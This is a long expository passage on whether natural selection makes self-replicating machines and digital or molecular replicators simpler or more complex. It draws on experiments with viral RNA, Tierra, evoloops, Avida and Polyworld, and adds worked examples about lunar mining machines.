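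But the argument needs many generations. A line of probes that crossed the galaxy in hops of 5 light years would go through about 20,000. *Space races* objects that long-range settlement, with each seed going directly to a distant target, could involve only a few generations, so competition among the settlers might lead to other strategies. Hanson (2008) writes that the settlers' behaviour will also depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A civilisation that could enforce one design on all its probes would remove the variation that his earlier model needs.

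### Machines that take other machines apart

A finished machine contains refined metal and working parts that another machine could reuse. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, suggests that cannibalising another probe would probably be the most energy-efficient way for a probe to copy itself. A mutation that allowed this would give its carriers a new resource and remove some of their competitors. It would also restore turnover in the population, even if the machines rarely wore out.

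Forgan wanted to know whether such predators could explain why nobody has seen an alien probe. The model covers 500 stars with probes travelling between them. If *R* is the number of prey at a star and *P* the number of predators, then, leaving out travel:

change in R = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

change in P = eRP − mP

Prey multiply at rate *b* until they approach *K*, the number the star's resources can support. Predators destroy them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet. Predators multiply only by consuming prey, at rate *e*, and die at rate *m*.

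This last assumption protects the prey, because the predators starve when prey become scarce, and the prey then recover. If resources are unlimited, the two populations rise and fall in turn, repeating every 8.6 million years in one run, but a limit on resources makes the swings die down. With the values Forgan used for a single star, the prey settle at about 1,000, although the star could support 20,000. Five hundred such stars would still have about half a million prey, and Forgan concludes that predators do not reduce the population enough to explain the absence of probes.

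*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* instead assumes that a probe that began to consume other probes could probably still use asteroids, so its numbers would not depend on prey. In the paper's main example, the original probes grow at a rate of 0.99 without predators, and the mutant predators grow at 0.75 without prey. Although the predators multiply more slowly on raw material, once they pass a certain number they destroy the original probes faster than those can reproduce, and the original probes die out. The predators then spread about as fast as the original probes would have, so the galaxy still fills with probes.

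Both models let predators and prey mix at each star. Wiley, who wrote before either model appeared, doubted that predators could catch most of their prey, because probes spread outwards in every direction at top speed and could hardly chase one another between the stars. A predator that arose behind the front would have to stop to copy itself. If it copied itself less often, it might overtake the prey in one direction, but it would miss those going every other way. Speed, which Hanson's model already favours, would best protect the prey at the front. Once probes had reached every star, the prey could no longer outrun the predators, and both models would become more realistic.

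## When selection makes replicators simpler

Many generations of selection need not make a machine more elaborate, contrary to the fifth premise. Every part takes time and material to build and makes the blueprint longer. If a part doesn't help the machine copy itself in its present surroundings, a mutant without that part can copy itself sooner.

### What an unused part costs

Suppose a mining machine takes 100 days to build a copy of itself, and spends 20 of those days building a crane that loads ore for its owners. The machine doesn't use the crane to gather metal or to build. A mutation deletes the crane from the blueprint, so the mutant's descendants need only 80 days per copy. In 400 days, an ordinary machine doubles four times and becomes 16 machines, while a craneless one doubles five times and becomes 32. The ratio of craneless to ordinary machines therefore doubles every 400 days.

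This remains true in a population of steady size, as long as breakdowns remove both kinds at the same rate. If one machine in a thousand lacks a crane at the start and nobody checks whether the ore arrives, the craneless machines spread as follows:

| Days | Share without a crane |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percent |
| 2,000 | 3 percent |
| 4,000 | 51 percent |
| 6,000 | 97 percent |
| 8,000 | 99.9 percent |

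After 22 years, almost no machine delivers ore. Owners who only counted their machines would see nothing wrong.

Selection removes a part only if it slows replication enough. If the machine copies a billion-bit blueprint at a million bits per second, copying takes 17 minutes of a 100-day replication cycle. Deleting a million useless bits would save one second, an advantage of about one part in nine million, which is too small to outweigh chance in a population of 1.6 million. Useless instructions can still decay, because errors in them do no harm and so accumulate. With 10⁻⁹ errors per bit at each copying, a million-bit section would gain an error about once every thousand generations. Bulky, slow-to-build parts would therefore disappear long before useless instructions did.

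### Viral RNA in a test tube

The best-known demonstration of this kind of loss used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a strand of RNA about 3,600 bases long, which carries instructions for the virus's protein coat and part of the enzyme that copies the strand. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to this RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible. They supplied the enzyme, so the RNA no longer needed instructions for making it.

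1. They put some viral RNA in a tube with the purified enzyme and the four building blocks of RNA, and left it for 20 minutes.
2. They moved 8 percent of the liquid to a fresh tube with new enzyme and building blocks, but no new RNA.
3. They repeated this until they had made 74 transfers. Along the way they cut the time in each tube to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes, to keep favouring the molecules that finished first.

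After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the ninth, the full-length strand had disappeared. The molecules kept shrinking in steps, and by the 74th transfer they had lost 83 percent of the original sequence.

The final molecules produced copies 15 times as fast as the original. Their shorter length, 17 percent of the original, would account for about a sixfold increase if the enzyme added bases at the same rate. But the enzyme also made 2.6 times as much RNA per minute from the new strand, and Mills and colleagues suggest that the strand had become better at interacting with it. The final variant also reached a steady rate of copying in a minute and a half, while the original took about six minutes, longer than each five-minute incubation at the end of the experiment.

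The enzyme copies only strands that it recognises, so the RNA could not lose the sequences needed for recognition. Selection therefore determined which parts the short surviving strands kept. Random fragments of the viral RNA, by contrast, cannot complete the copying process.

### Parasites in Tierra

In the RNA experiment, the researchers provided the copying machinery. Other replicators can also provide it, as they did in Tierra, a software world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes programs that compete for processor time, which Ray compares to energy, and for memory, which he compares to space. He ran them on a simulated computer with its own language, partly so that mutations would be less likely to break them and partly so that they could not spread to real computers.

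Ray wrote the first program himself. It has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself. It locates its parts using markers, short patterns of instructions that do nothing else. The program measures itself by finding the markers at its beginning and end, requests a block of memory of that size, and runs a copying routine, which has its own marker. Once the memory holds about 375 such programs, Tierra begins removing some, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors.

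A single flipped bit can turn this program into the ancestor of a parasite. In an example from Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the flip changes the marker of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its offspring lack the copying routine. When an offspring searches for the routine's marker, it finds the one in a neighbouring program and runs that program's code. This works because Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other's memory but lets them read and run it. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, reports that such programs can copy themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts because they have only about half as much to copy.

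But a parasite in Tierra cannot replace its hosts completely. When hosts become rare, most parasites are too far from a copying routine to use one, so they fail to reproduce and Tierra removes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in turn. The RNA molecules had no such limit, because every new tube contained fresh enzyme no matter how few intact strands were left.

The hosts also changed. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the 45-instruction parasite, which soon died out when Ray placed it among them. Programs of that length sometimes dominated for long periods while new parasites appeared and failed. Ray then tested fifteen 51-instruction parasites against one of the resistant hosts and found one that could coexist with it.

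Other hosts, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor starts making hyper-parasites. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Such contests can also make replicators more complex, as the next section discusses, but here they made them simpler still. Once hyper-parasites dominated, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could copy themselves only next to similar programs, followed by 27-instruction cheats that exploited those programs.

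Even programs that could copy themselves without a neighbour became much shorter. In runs that favoured small size, the shortest had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor steps, compared with 839 for Ray's original. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, apparently because no small change would have improved them.

A shorter program could copy itself in a more intricate way. After a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program of 36 instructions, less than half the length of its ancestor. It copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, while the ancestor copied one. This technique, which programmers call unrolling the loop, saves time because the program checks less often whether it has finished.

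### Loops on a grid

The programs in Tierra needed a central system to mutate them, share out time and remove the dead, but evoloops have none. Evoloops are patterns on a grid of squares, in which each square changes state according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. They descend from the loop that Langton published in 1984, which made exact copies of itself. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) calls evoloops the first patterns of this kind to evolve by natural selection.

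An evoloop carries its blueprint as a series of signals circulating inside a square or rectangular outline. The signals make an arm grow out of the loop, turn left three times and join with itself. The new loop then separates, with its own copy of the signals. The rules for individual grid squares produce both mutation and death. When two loops collide during copying, the signals that reach the offspring may change, and a crowded loop can break down and leave room for others.

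*Spontaneous evolution of the evoloops in finite space* (Sayama, 1998) describes a run that began with a loop of size 13 on a grid of 200 by 200 squares. Smaller loops appeared and displaced larger ones until loops of size 4 filled the grid. *Complex Genetic Evolution of Self-Replicating Loops* (Salzberg, Antony and Sayama) reports the same result starting from size 8 on a much larger grid. Smaller loops take less time to build, but loops below size 4 cannot copy themselves because they have too little room for the necessary signals.

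Shrinking also left the loops with much less capacity for further change. Salzberg and colleagues counted 3,003 self-copying varieties of size 8 and over two billion of size 18, but only 15 of size 4. Among those 15, selection still favoured varieties that formed dense colonies and held out against competitors. But with so few possible forms, heredity had become limited in Zachar and Szathmáry's sense, and the population could soon produce few new varieties.

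Salzberg and colleagues then blocked the shrinking. They gave the first loop a sequence of signals that mutation could not break up and that was too long for any self-copying loop smaller than size 15. Different varieties now replaced one another for more than six million time steps, with a general tendency towards larger loops, until the population died out. Size still mattered, but much less. Going from size 4 to size 5 makes a loop's sides 25 percent longer, whereas going from size 15 to size 16 makes them only about 7 percent longer. Other differences between loops could therefore outweigh the disadvantage of being larger.

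### What the environment supplies

Whether selection removes a part depends largely on whether the surroundings supply, free of charge, what the part would otherwise provide:

| Replicator | Supplied free | Lost | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral RNA | Copying enzyme and building blocks | 83 percent of the sequence | Whatever the enzyme must recognise |
| Tierra parasite | A neighbour's copying routine | Its own copying routine | Code for measuring itself and requesting memory |
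| Mining machine | Freedom to gather metal without delivering ore | The crane | Equipment for gathering metal and building |

If one of these supplies stops, the part it replaced becomes essential. Viral RNA that had lost its instructions for the enzyme could not multiply in a tube without that enzyme, just as the 45-instruction parasite could not copy itself alone.

Designers could therefore unintentionally make their machines dependent on them. If the owners of a lunar factory ship in free computer chips, machines without chip-making equipment copy themselves faster and spread. Selection does not preserve the equipment for later use, so when the shipments end, perhaps hundreds of generations later, no machine can build another. Ending the shipments has the same effect as withholding salt from the machines in Ellery and Eiben's proposal, except that here evolution creates the dependence.

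Scarce resources can have the opposite effect. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, repeated the RNA experiment with one of the four building blocks in short supply. After ten transfers at 2 percent of the usual amount and forty more at 1 percent, they had a variant that doubled in 1.16 minutes at the lower level. An earlier variant, which they had selected only for speed with all four building blocks plentiful, took 1.81 minutes to double at that level.

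Levisohn and Spiegelman found no significant change in the new variant's length or in how much of the scarce building block it used. It also did better when any of the other three building blocks was scarce, so they suspected that its folded shape helped the enzyme work with less material. In another series, they added a substance that interferes with copying, and after 19 transfers the doubling time in its presence had fallen from 4.1 minutes to 2.0. Without the substance, the old and new variants were equally fast. These molecules had already lost most of the viral sequence, but they could still gain new abilities that their surroundings favored.

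The effect of the environment is even clearer in Tierra, because Ray could choose how to divide processor time among programs. Copying takes roughly ten steps per instruction, so a program of 80 instructions needs about 800 steps and one of 160 needs about 1,600. If every program gets 40 steps per turn, the short one finishes in 20 turns and the long one in 40. If each gets as many steps per turn as it has instructions, both finish in ten turns. If the number of steps per turn grows faster than length, the longer program finishes first.

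When Ray gave every program equal turns, the programs shrank. When each program's time was proportional to its length, communities of programs with 80-odd instructions lasted for hundreds of millions of steps or more, then suddenly gave way to programs of 400 to 800. When the rule favoured large programs, program length levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions in most runs, but one run produced programs of more than 23,000. A longer program is not necessarily more capable, but these runs show that Ray's rule for sharing time caused the shrinking, not self-copying itself.

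### Checking the task

The same reasoning suggests how owners could keep the crane. They would have to make copying depend on delivering ore. Suppose they inspect every machine's deliveries once every 100 days and scrap some of those that deliver nothing. Without inspections, craneless machines gain about 19 percent on the others in that time. The outcome depends on how many of them each inspection catches:

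| Craneless machines caught | Number of craneless machines for each ordinary one |
|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 400 days |
| 10 percent | Doubles about every 1,000 days |
| 16 percent | Stays about the same |
| 50 percent | Falls by about 40 percent every 100 days |

Weak inspections only slow the loss of cranes, but moderately reliable ones reverse it. If half the population had already lost its cranes, inspections that caught 50 percent of the craneless replicators would reduce their share to about half a percent in 1,000 days.

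The outcome also depends on what the owners check. If they look only for a crane, a machine that spends two days building a dummy crane will pass. Such a machine needs 82 days per copy, so it would spread almost as fast as craneless machines would without any inspections. The owners would catch both kinds by weighing the ore.

Owners could also reward deliveries instead of scrapping machines. A complete machine must work 25 percent faster to build a copy in 80 days. If owners gave it enough extra power or refined metal to do that in return for delivering ore, the crane would no longer be a disadvantage. With any larger reward, machines with cranes would outcompete those without. Ray proposed something similar for Tierra, whose programs did no useful work. He would insert a piece of an ordinary application into a self-copying program and give the program more processor time the better that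 piece performed.

By 1960, Barricelli had tried making copying depend on a task. *From Idea to Reality* describes how he changed his self-copying numbers so that two groups competing for the same place had to play a simple board game, Tac Tix, and the winner took the place. Part of each group served as its playing strategy. In several runs, a growing fraction of the groups played with some skill. The improvement was inconsistent, and in at least one run a parasite evolved that disrupted its host's progress. Making copying depend on a task can therefore lead selection to preserve an ability, but other replicators may still evolve ways to bypass the task.

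### How far the evidence reaches

Replicators can become larger as they evolve to copy faster. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) describes programs that each train a small neural network to write out the program's own code, then launch two altered copies once the network succeeds. Only 16 programs could run at once, so those that trained fastest tended to spread. Over 500 programs, the average time to reproduce fell from 175 seconds to 41, while the number of hidden neurons, the network's internal units, rose from 16 to an average of 31. The learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step of training, also rose about fifteenfold, so the extra neurons may explain only part of the speedup. But they clearly did not prevent it, and a larger part can make copying faster overall if it shortens the rest of the work.

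Selection for copying need not shorten or simplify a replicator. Sayama (2024), in *Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry*, reports that an earlier version of his simulated chemistry showed continuous adaptation and unbounded growth in the size of its replicators. Losses do occur in more elaborate systems, including a self-copying language model that lost its attention layer, which a later section describes.

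The clearest cases of replicators shrinking come from environments that were unusually easy to copy in. Mills and colleagues provided the enzyme, the building blocks and a constant temperature, and deliberately selected whatever finished copying first. A machine on the Moon would have to find ore, refine it, survive the cold and repair its tools before it could copy itself, so many more of its parts would contribute to copying.

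The surroundings were also steady, which made it safe to lose a part that would matter only occasionally. Suppose machines without a heater gain 1 percent on machines with one in each generation, because they have one less part to build. Now and then a cold spell destroys nine tenths of the machines without heaters and none of the others. If cold spells come every 100 generations, the machines without heaters multiply 2.7-fold relative to the others between spells and then lose 90 percent, so machines with heaters win in the long run. With 300 generations between spells, the gain is about twentyfold, which more than makes up for the loss. Machines with heaters win only if the cold returns within about 230 generations, which is more than three times as long as the original RNA experiment if each transfer counts as one generation.

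## When selection makes replicators more complex

The fifth premise requires selection to build features that the first machines lacked, out of several parts that depend on one another. This is more than preserving a feature that a machine already has, such as a heater where cold recurs. Self-copying programs have evolved such complex features in several experiments, but only in some environments, and experimenters don't all mean the same thing by complexity.

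### Three measures of complexity

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of parts, or of kinds of part. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* describes this as the most common measure in empirical studies, partly because it is easy to apply. The same paper notes that complexity at one level is often a poor guide to complexity at another, so an animal with more genes need not have more organs.

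A second measure, the one by which complex adaptations are complex, counts the parts that one function needs. An investigator disables the parts one at a time and notes which losses stop the function. A machine's frame might have a thousand bolts and survive the loss of any one, while a drill with eight parts might stop if any were missing.

The third measure is the amount of information that a blueprint holds about its environment. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) estimates it by comparing blueprints across a population. If every member has the same symbol at some position, changes there are probably harmful, and selection has removed the members that carried them. If the symbol varies freely, it probably does nothing.

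Let *p* be the share of the population that has a particular symbol at position *i*. The entropy, or disorder, of that position is a sum over all the possible symbols:

H(i) = −Σ p log p

With logarithms to the base of the number of possible symbols, H is 0 when every member has the same symbol and 1 when all symbols are equally common. The complexity of a blueprint with L symbols is its length minus its total entropy:

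C = L − [H(1) + H(2) + … + H(L)]

For a blueprint of four symbols, written in the four letters of DNA, the calculation might go as follows:

| Position | Symbols in the population | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All A | 0 |
| 2 | All C | 0 |
| 3 | Half A, half G | 0.5 |
| 4 | A quarter each of A, C, G and T | 1 |

The total entropy is 1.5, so the complexity is 2.5 symbols. Adding ten positions that vary freely would add ten to both the length and the entropy, so the complexity would stay at 2.5.

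The information is always about a particular environment. Adami and colleagues give the example of a bacterium whose complexity is a little under a million base pairs in the human nose but close to zero almost everywhere else, because it cannot survive there.

They argue that under certain conditions this kind of complexity can only increase. The environment and the length of the blueprint must stay fixed, the population must be large and asexual, and fitness must depend only on a replicator's own blueprint. Selection then removes mutants that have lost information and keeps those that have gained some. In one run of Avida, the software world that LaBar and colleagues later used, the programs had a fixed length of 100 instructions. Over 203 generations, which included one major improvement, the complexity of the most common program rose from 49.4 instructions to 55.0.

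Adami and colleagues also list several reasons complexity may fail to increase. A change in the environment can make stored information worthless. Sexual reproduction can let harmful mutations accumulate, and a small population can lose information through Muller's ratchet. Simple environments produce only simple blueprints, and as an example they cite the viral RNA that shrank in experiments by Mills and colleagues.

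*Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011) points out that the measure gives its highest possible score to a population of identical copies. A hundred new lunar machines with the same billion-bit blueprint would score a billion bits, even if half the blueprint were comments. Adami and colleagues avoid this problem by waiting for the useless positions to diverge, or by testing every possible mutation separately. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that the underlying concept may include aspects of the environment that have no effect on fitness. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* notes that pooling several species lowers the score, although a system with more species seems more complex. It suggests measuring each species separately and adding the results.

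A rising score therefore means that selection is preserving more of the blueprint. The machine may or may not have gained a feature made of interdependent parts.

### Building a hard operation from easier ones

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues looked for such features directly. They wrote an ancestor program for Avida with 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 were filler. They filled each population with 3,600 copies and let it evolve for the equivalent of about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

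Programs got extra processor time if they read strings of 32 bits and wrote out the correct result of a logical operation. Avida's instructions include only one such operation, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so a program has to build the others by combining NANDs. The hardest of the nine rewarded operations was EQU, which gives 1 wherever two strings agree. EQU needs at least five NANDs, along with instructions that store and move the intermediate results. The shortest version the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

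The ancestor could perform none of the nine operations, and no single mutation could give it even the easiest. The researchers varied which operations earned a reward:

| Operations that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

No particular easier operation was essential, but the populations needed some of them to evolve EQU. Populations rewarded only for EQU had more chances to evolve it, because their programs stayed short and reproduced quickly. They produced an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when all nine operations earned a reward.

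Lenski and colleagues traced one line of programs that evolved EQU. The ability appeared at the 111th step, counting only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 of these destroyed the ability, and 22 of the 35 were also necessary for easier operations. So although a single mutation completed EQU, selection had already assembled most of the instructions it needed, because they had other uses.

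Two of the harmful steps cut fitness by more than half. One of them came immediately before EQU and left the program unable to perform NAND. Only two programs ever had that blueprint, but the next mutation in one of their offspring produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in that offspring, it could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful when it appeared one step earlier.

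Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution: The erratic path towards complexity*, doubt that most real organisms could often take such routes. A mutation that lowers fitness by a share *s* lasts for about 1/*s* generations, and the second mutation has to occur in that time. If the two arise at rates *u*₁ and *u*₂, useful pairs become established at a rate of about:

u₁u₂ / s

A single helpful mutation becomes established at a rate of about *u*₁. Avida's programs miscopied one instruction in 400, so a helpful pair whose first mutation halves fitness is about 1/200 as likely to become established as a single helpful mutation. With one error per billion bits, the pair is only one 500-millionth as likely. Even if 1.6 million lunar machines replaced themselves every generation, they would need about 300 billion generations to produce one particular pair. Machines copied this accurately would have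 to evolve through steps that were each harmless or helpful.

### What the experimenters supplied

EQU evolved because the researchers rewarded the steps that led to it. Performing an operation multiplied a program's processor time, by 2 for the easiest operations and by 32 for EQU. A program that performed all nine would get about 34 million times as much time as an equally long program that performed none. The researchers also gave every program time in proportion to its length, which removes the disadvantage of a long blueprint, as Ray had found in Tierra.

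Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck". They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, because in that theory complex features arise from simpler ones that were already useful. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves open whether the surroundings of self-copying machines would provide a similar series of useful steps.

Selection might make self-copying machines more complex in some features but not in others. Suppose a mining machine finds ore by drilling at random. A crude light sensor that steers it towards dark rock would help a little, a sensor that compares two colours would help more, and a simple camera would help even more. Chip-making equipment, however, produces no working chips if it can perform only half the steps. It could still evolve if its components were useful separately, as a furnace might be for making glass, but selection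 would not preserve them just because they could later help make chips.

The environment also determines whether a part's benefit exceeds the resources it uses. Seoane and Solé (2018), in *Information theory, predictability and the emergence of complex life*, propose that complex organisms can compete with simple, fast-copying ones when the benefit of predicting their surroundings exceeds the resources that prediction requires. As an illustration, suppose a machine gathers 1 kilogram of metal on a calm day and nothing in a dust storm, and that a storm does 2 kilograms' worth of damage to an unsheltered machine. A sensor that predicts storms perfectly uses the equivalent of 0.1 kilograms a day. If storms come on one day in ten, machines with the sensor gain 0.8 kilograms a day and those without it gain 0.7. If storms come on one day in fifty, the figures are 0.88 and 0.94, and selection removes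 the sensor. The sensor gives a net benefit only if storms come on more than 5 percent of days.

### Hosts and parasites

Competitors, rather than an experimenter, can provide the useful steps. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used the same nine operations in Avida but gave no extra reward for the harder ones. A program needed to perform only one operation to obtain resources, and the first programs could perform only NOT, one of the two easiest. In half of the runs, they added parasites. A parasite could infect any host that shared at least one operation with it, and then took 80 percent of the host's processor time.

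EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up with much simpler operations than hosts that still had parasites, but somewhat more complex ones than hosts that never had any.

Zaman and colleagues found that individual parasites often performed four or five operations, including ones that most hosts had abandoned. A host could therefore escape its parasites by changing to a new operation but not by returning to an old one, and the new operations were usually harder. To test whether this explained the hosts' growing complexity, the researchers selected a single resistant host, then a single parasite that could infect it, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Keeping only one parasite each time removed the advantage of being able to infect many kinds of host, and the hosts became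 no more complex than hosts without parasites.

Hosts became most complex when the parasites could evolve in response to them. In one set of runs, the researchers kept the mixture of parasites as it had been halfway through an earlier run. In another, they replayed the changes in the mixture from an earlier run, so the parasites varied but did not respond to the hosts. In both cases the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond.

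Hosts that evolved with parasites also became more evolvable. Mutations that swapped one operation for another were more than ten times as common in them as in hosts that evolved alone.

The experiment removed the graded rewards but kept other rules that made the result possible. There were only nine operations, and a parasite had to match one that its host performed. Machines that take other machines apart for materials would create similar pressure only if each could dismantle some designs and not others. If a cutting torch opened every kind of hull, a new hull shape would give no protection.

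### Networks, mergers and spare parts

A population can also become more complex through the relations among its members. The viral RNA of Mills and colleagues shrank in tubes that always contained the copying enzyme. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (2022), Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi instead used RNA that carried the instructions for its own copying enzyme. They supplied the machinery that turns those instructions into protein. A strand that lost its instructions could still multiply by using another strand's enzyme, so parasites could arise, as they did in Tierra.

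Over a long experiment, the original RNA diversified into several lines of hosts and parasites. Their numbers swung up and down at first and gradually became steadier. The final population was a network of five lines, some of which helped others multiply. The population became more complex because it contained more kinds of RNA that depended on one another, but the individual strands did not necessarily become more elaborate.

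Parasites may make such networks easier to form. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* used simulations and measurements on RNA from the earlier experiments to examine which combinations of two or three replicators could last. The combinations that lasted under the widest range of conditions were one host with a parasite and two hosts with a parasite. A single replicator could therefore acquire a parasite first and a second host later, and the combination at each step would be fairly stable.

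Replicators that depend on one another can merge into one. *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* (Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2023) reports an experiment in which RNA molecules evolved towards such a merger. A longer molecule takes longer to copy, but merging has an advantage when the molecules live in small compartments that divide. Suppose there are equal numbers of molecules A and B, a compartment needs both, and each new compartment receives two molecules at random. Half of the new compartments get two of the same kind and fail. If A and B are joined, every compartment that receives a molecule has both sets of instructions.

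The same could happen to a mining machine and a smelting machine that each need the other's products. If they travelled separately to new sites, some sites would have miners without smelters. A combined machine would take longer to build, but it could found a new colony alone. But merging two machines would be much harder than joining two molecules end to end, because the combined body would need a frame, a power supply and controls that suited both.

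Complexity can also grow through duplication. If a machine has only one drill, a mutation that turns it into something else is usually fatal. But if an earlier mutation has duplicated the section of blueprint that describes the drill, one drill can keep cutting while the other changes, perhaps into a screw that lifts broken ore. By Adami and colleagues' definition, the duplicate adds no complexity until it has a function of its own, but they describe added length as "blank tape" on which selection can later record information.

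Until the second drill has a use, it only adds to the time and material needed for each copy. Suppose it slows copying by 0.5 percent. In a population of 100 machines, chance outweighs any difference smaller than about 1 percent, so the drill might survive long enough to become useful. Among 1.6 million machines, selection would remove it. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2016) reports that small populations in Avida experiments acquired longer blueprints by keeping slightly harmful insertions, while large ones gained them through rare insertions that helped immediately. Populations of intermediate size were less likely to evolve longer blueprints by either route.

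A longer blueprint has more sections to duplicate, so its growth could accelerate. *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* argues that this effect has made the functional part of genomes grow exponentially over the history of life, by a factor of about 7.8 every billion years. According to the paper, the data are consistent with exponential growth but do not prove it.

### Complexity that nothing favours

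Some biologists doubt that selection for complexity explains the long-term trend towards more complex life. The first organisms were necessarily simple. Their descendants could hardly become simpler and still live, so even undirected change would have made some of them more complex. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared this to a drunkard who leaves a pub and staggers at random between its wall and the kerb. He can't go through the wall, so he eventually reaches the kerb.

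Suppose many lines of machines start with the smallest possible number of parts. In each generation, every line gains or loses one part with equal probability, except that a line at the minimum can only gain. The average line has about 8 parts more than the minimum after 100 generations, and about 80 more after 10,000, even though nothing favours the extra parts. Nearly a quarter of the lines still have no more than two extra parts after 100 generations. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that parts also tend to become different from one another without selection, because each accumulates its own chance changes. Two identical drills would gradually become two kinds of drill, whether or not the difference was useful.

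Zaman and colleagues think the drunkard's walk explains why their hosts without parasites became slightly more complex on average, even though harder operations brought them no extra reward. Those hosts began with one of the easiest operations, so any mutant that could do less could not reproduce.

This explanation applies less well to engineered machines, because they start far above the minimum. A lunar factory with thousands of parts could lose some that it did not need, so random change would make it simpler as well as more complex, and selection would favour the simpler versions because each part takes resources to copy. In another experiment, Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that could already perform EQU. Without parasites, the hosts lost most of that complexity and ended at about the same level as hosts that had started with NOT.

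To separate the effects of selection from those of chance, Yaeger and colleagues compared evolution with and without selection. They used Polyworld, a simulated world in which creatures with small neural networks for brains move about, eat, fight and mate. They measured how far the neurons in each brain both work together and specialise, and counted a brain as complex if its neurons did a good deal of both. They let ten populations evolve normally for about 400 generations and recorded every birth and death. They then reran each simulation with the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but chose at random which creatures reproduced and which died, so mutation continued without selection.

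At first, complexity rose faster with selection. The original creatures could not sustain their numbers, so more capable brains were a clear advantage. After about 4,000 of the 30,000 time steps, most populations had found a way of life that was good enough, and complexity levelled off. Complexity kept rising in the runs without selection. It overtook the runs with selection at around 7,000 steps and was significantly higher from about 8,000, at roughly 0.33 compared with 0.275. Selection was now holding complexity below the level that random mutation reached, because most changes made a successful brain worse. In three of the ten populations, complexity rose again late in the run, apparently because a new or improved behaviour appeared.

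Selection therefore raised complexity for a time and then held it steady. Yaeger and colleagues expect selection to reduce complexity where its disadvantages outweigh its benefits, as when animals in dark caves lose their eyes, but these runs did not test that. In a preliminary experiment, they rewarded complexity itself. The measure rose to about 0.9, roughly three times its level under natural selection, but the creatures only spun around, which shows that a high complexity score does not guarantee useful ability.

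Other simulations link complexity more closely to performance. In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) evolved the brains of simple creatures that had to cross a maze quickly, over tens of thousands of generations. The minimum brain complexity needed for a given level of fitness rose with fitness, although creatures could exceed that minimum. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, the bodies of simulated robots tended to become more complex as the robots evolved to travel farther across icy ground. In both cases the experimenters set a task hard enough to need complexity. A machine that can copy itself without solving hard problems does not face this pressure to become more complex.

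### Why artificial worlds stop producing novelty

Self-copying can need very little complexity. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with random programs that could not copy themselves. They let the programs modify themselves and one another, without setting any goal. Self-copying programs tended to arise, and more complex dynamics followed.

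The follow-up by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, separates the first appearance of such a program from its spread. BFF is a simple programming language, and each program is a string of 64 bytes. The system repeatedly picks two strings at random, joins them, runs the result as one program and separates them again. On average, the researchers had to test about 5 million programs before the first self-copier appeared. They then replaced the interactions with random generation:

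| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them working commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with a useful starting position for copying made more likely | 94,000 |

Interaction was therefore not an especially effective way to find self-copiers, though self-copiers could not spread without it. Knierim and colleagues also tested whether self-copiers arose in stages, with small copied pieces combining into larger ones. They cancelled every interaction that would have built up pieces beyond a set limit. Self-copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but they no longer took over.

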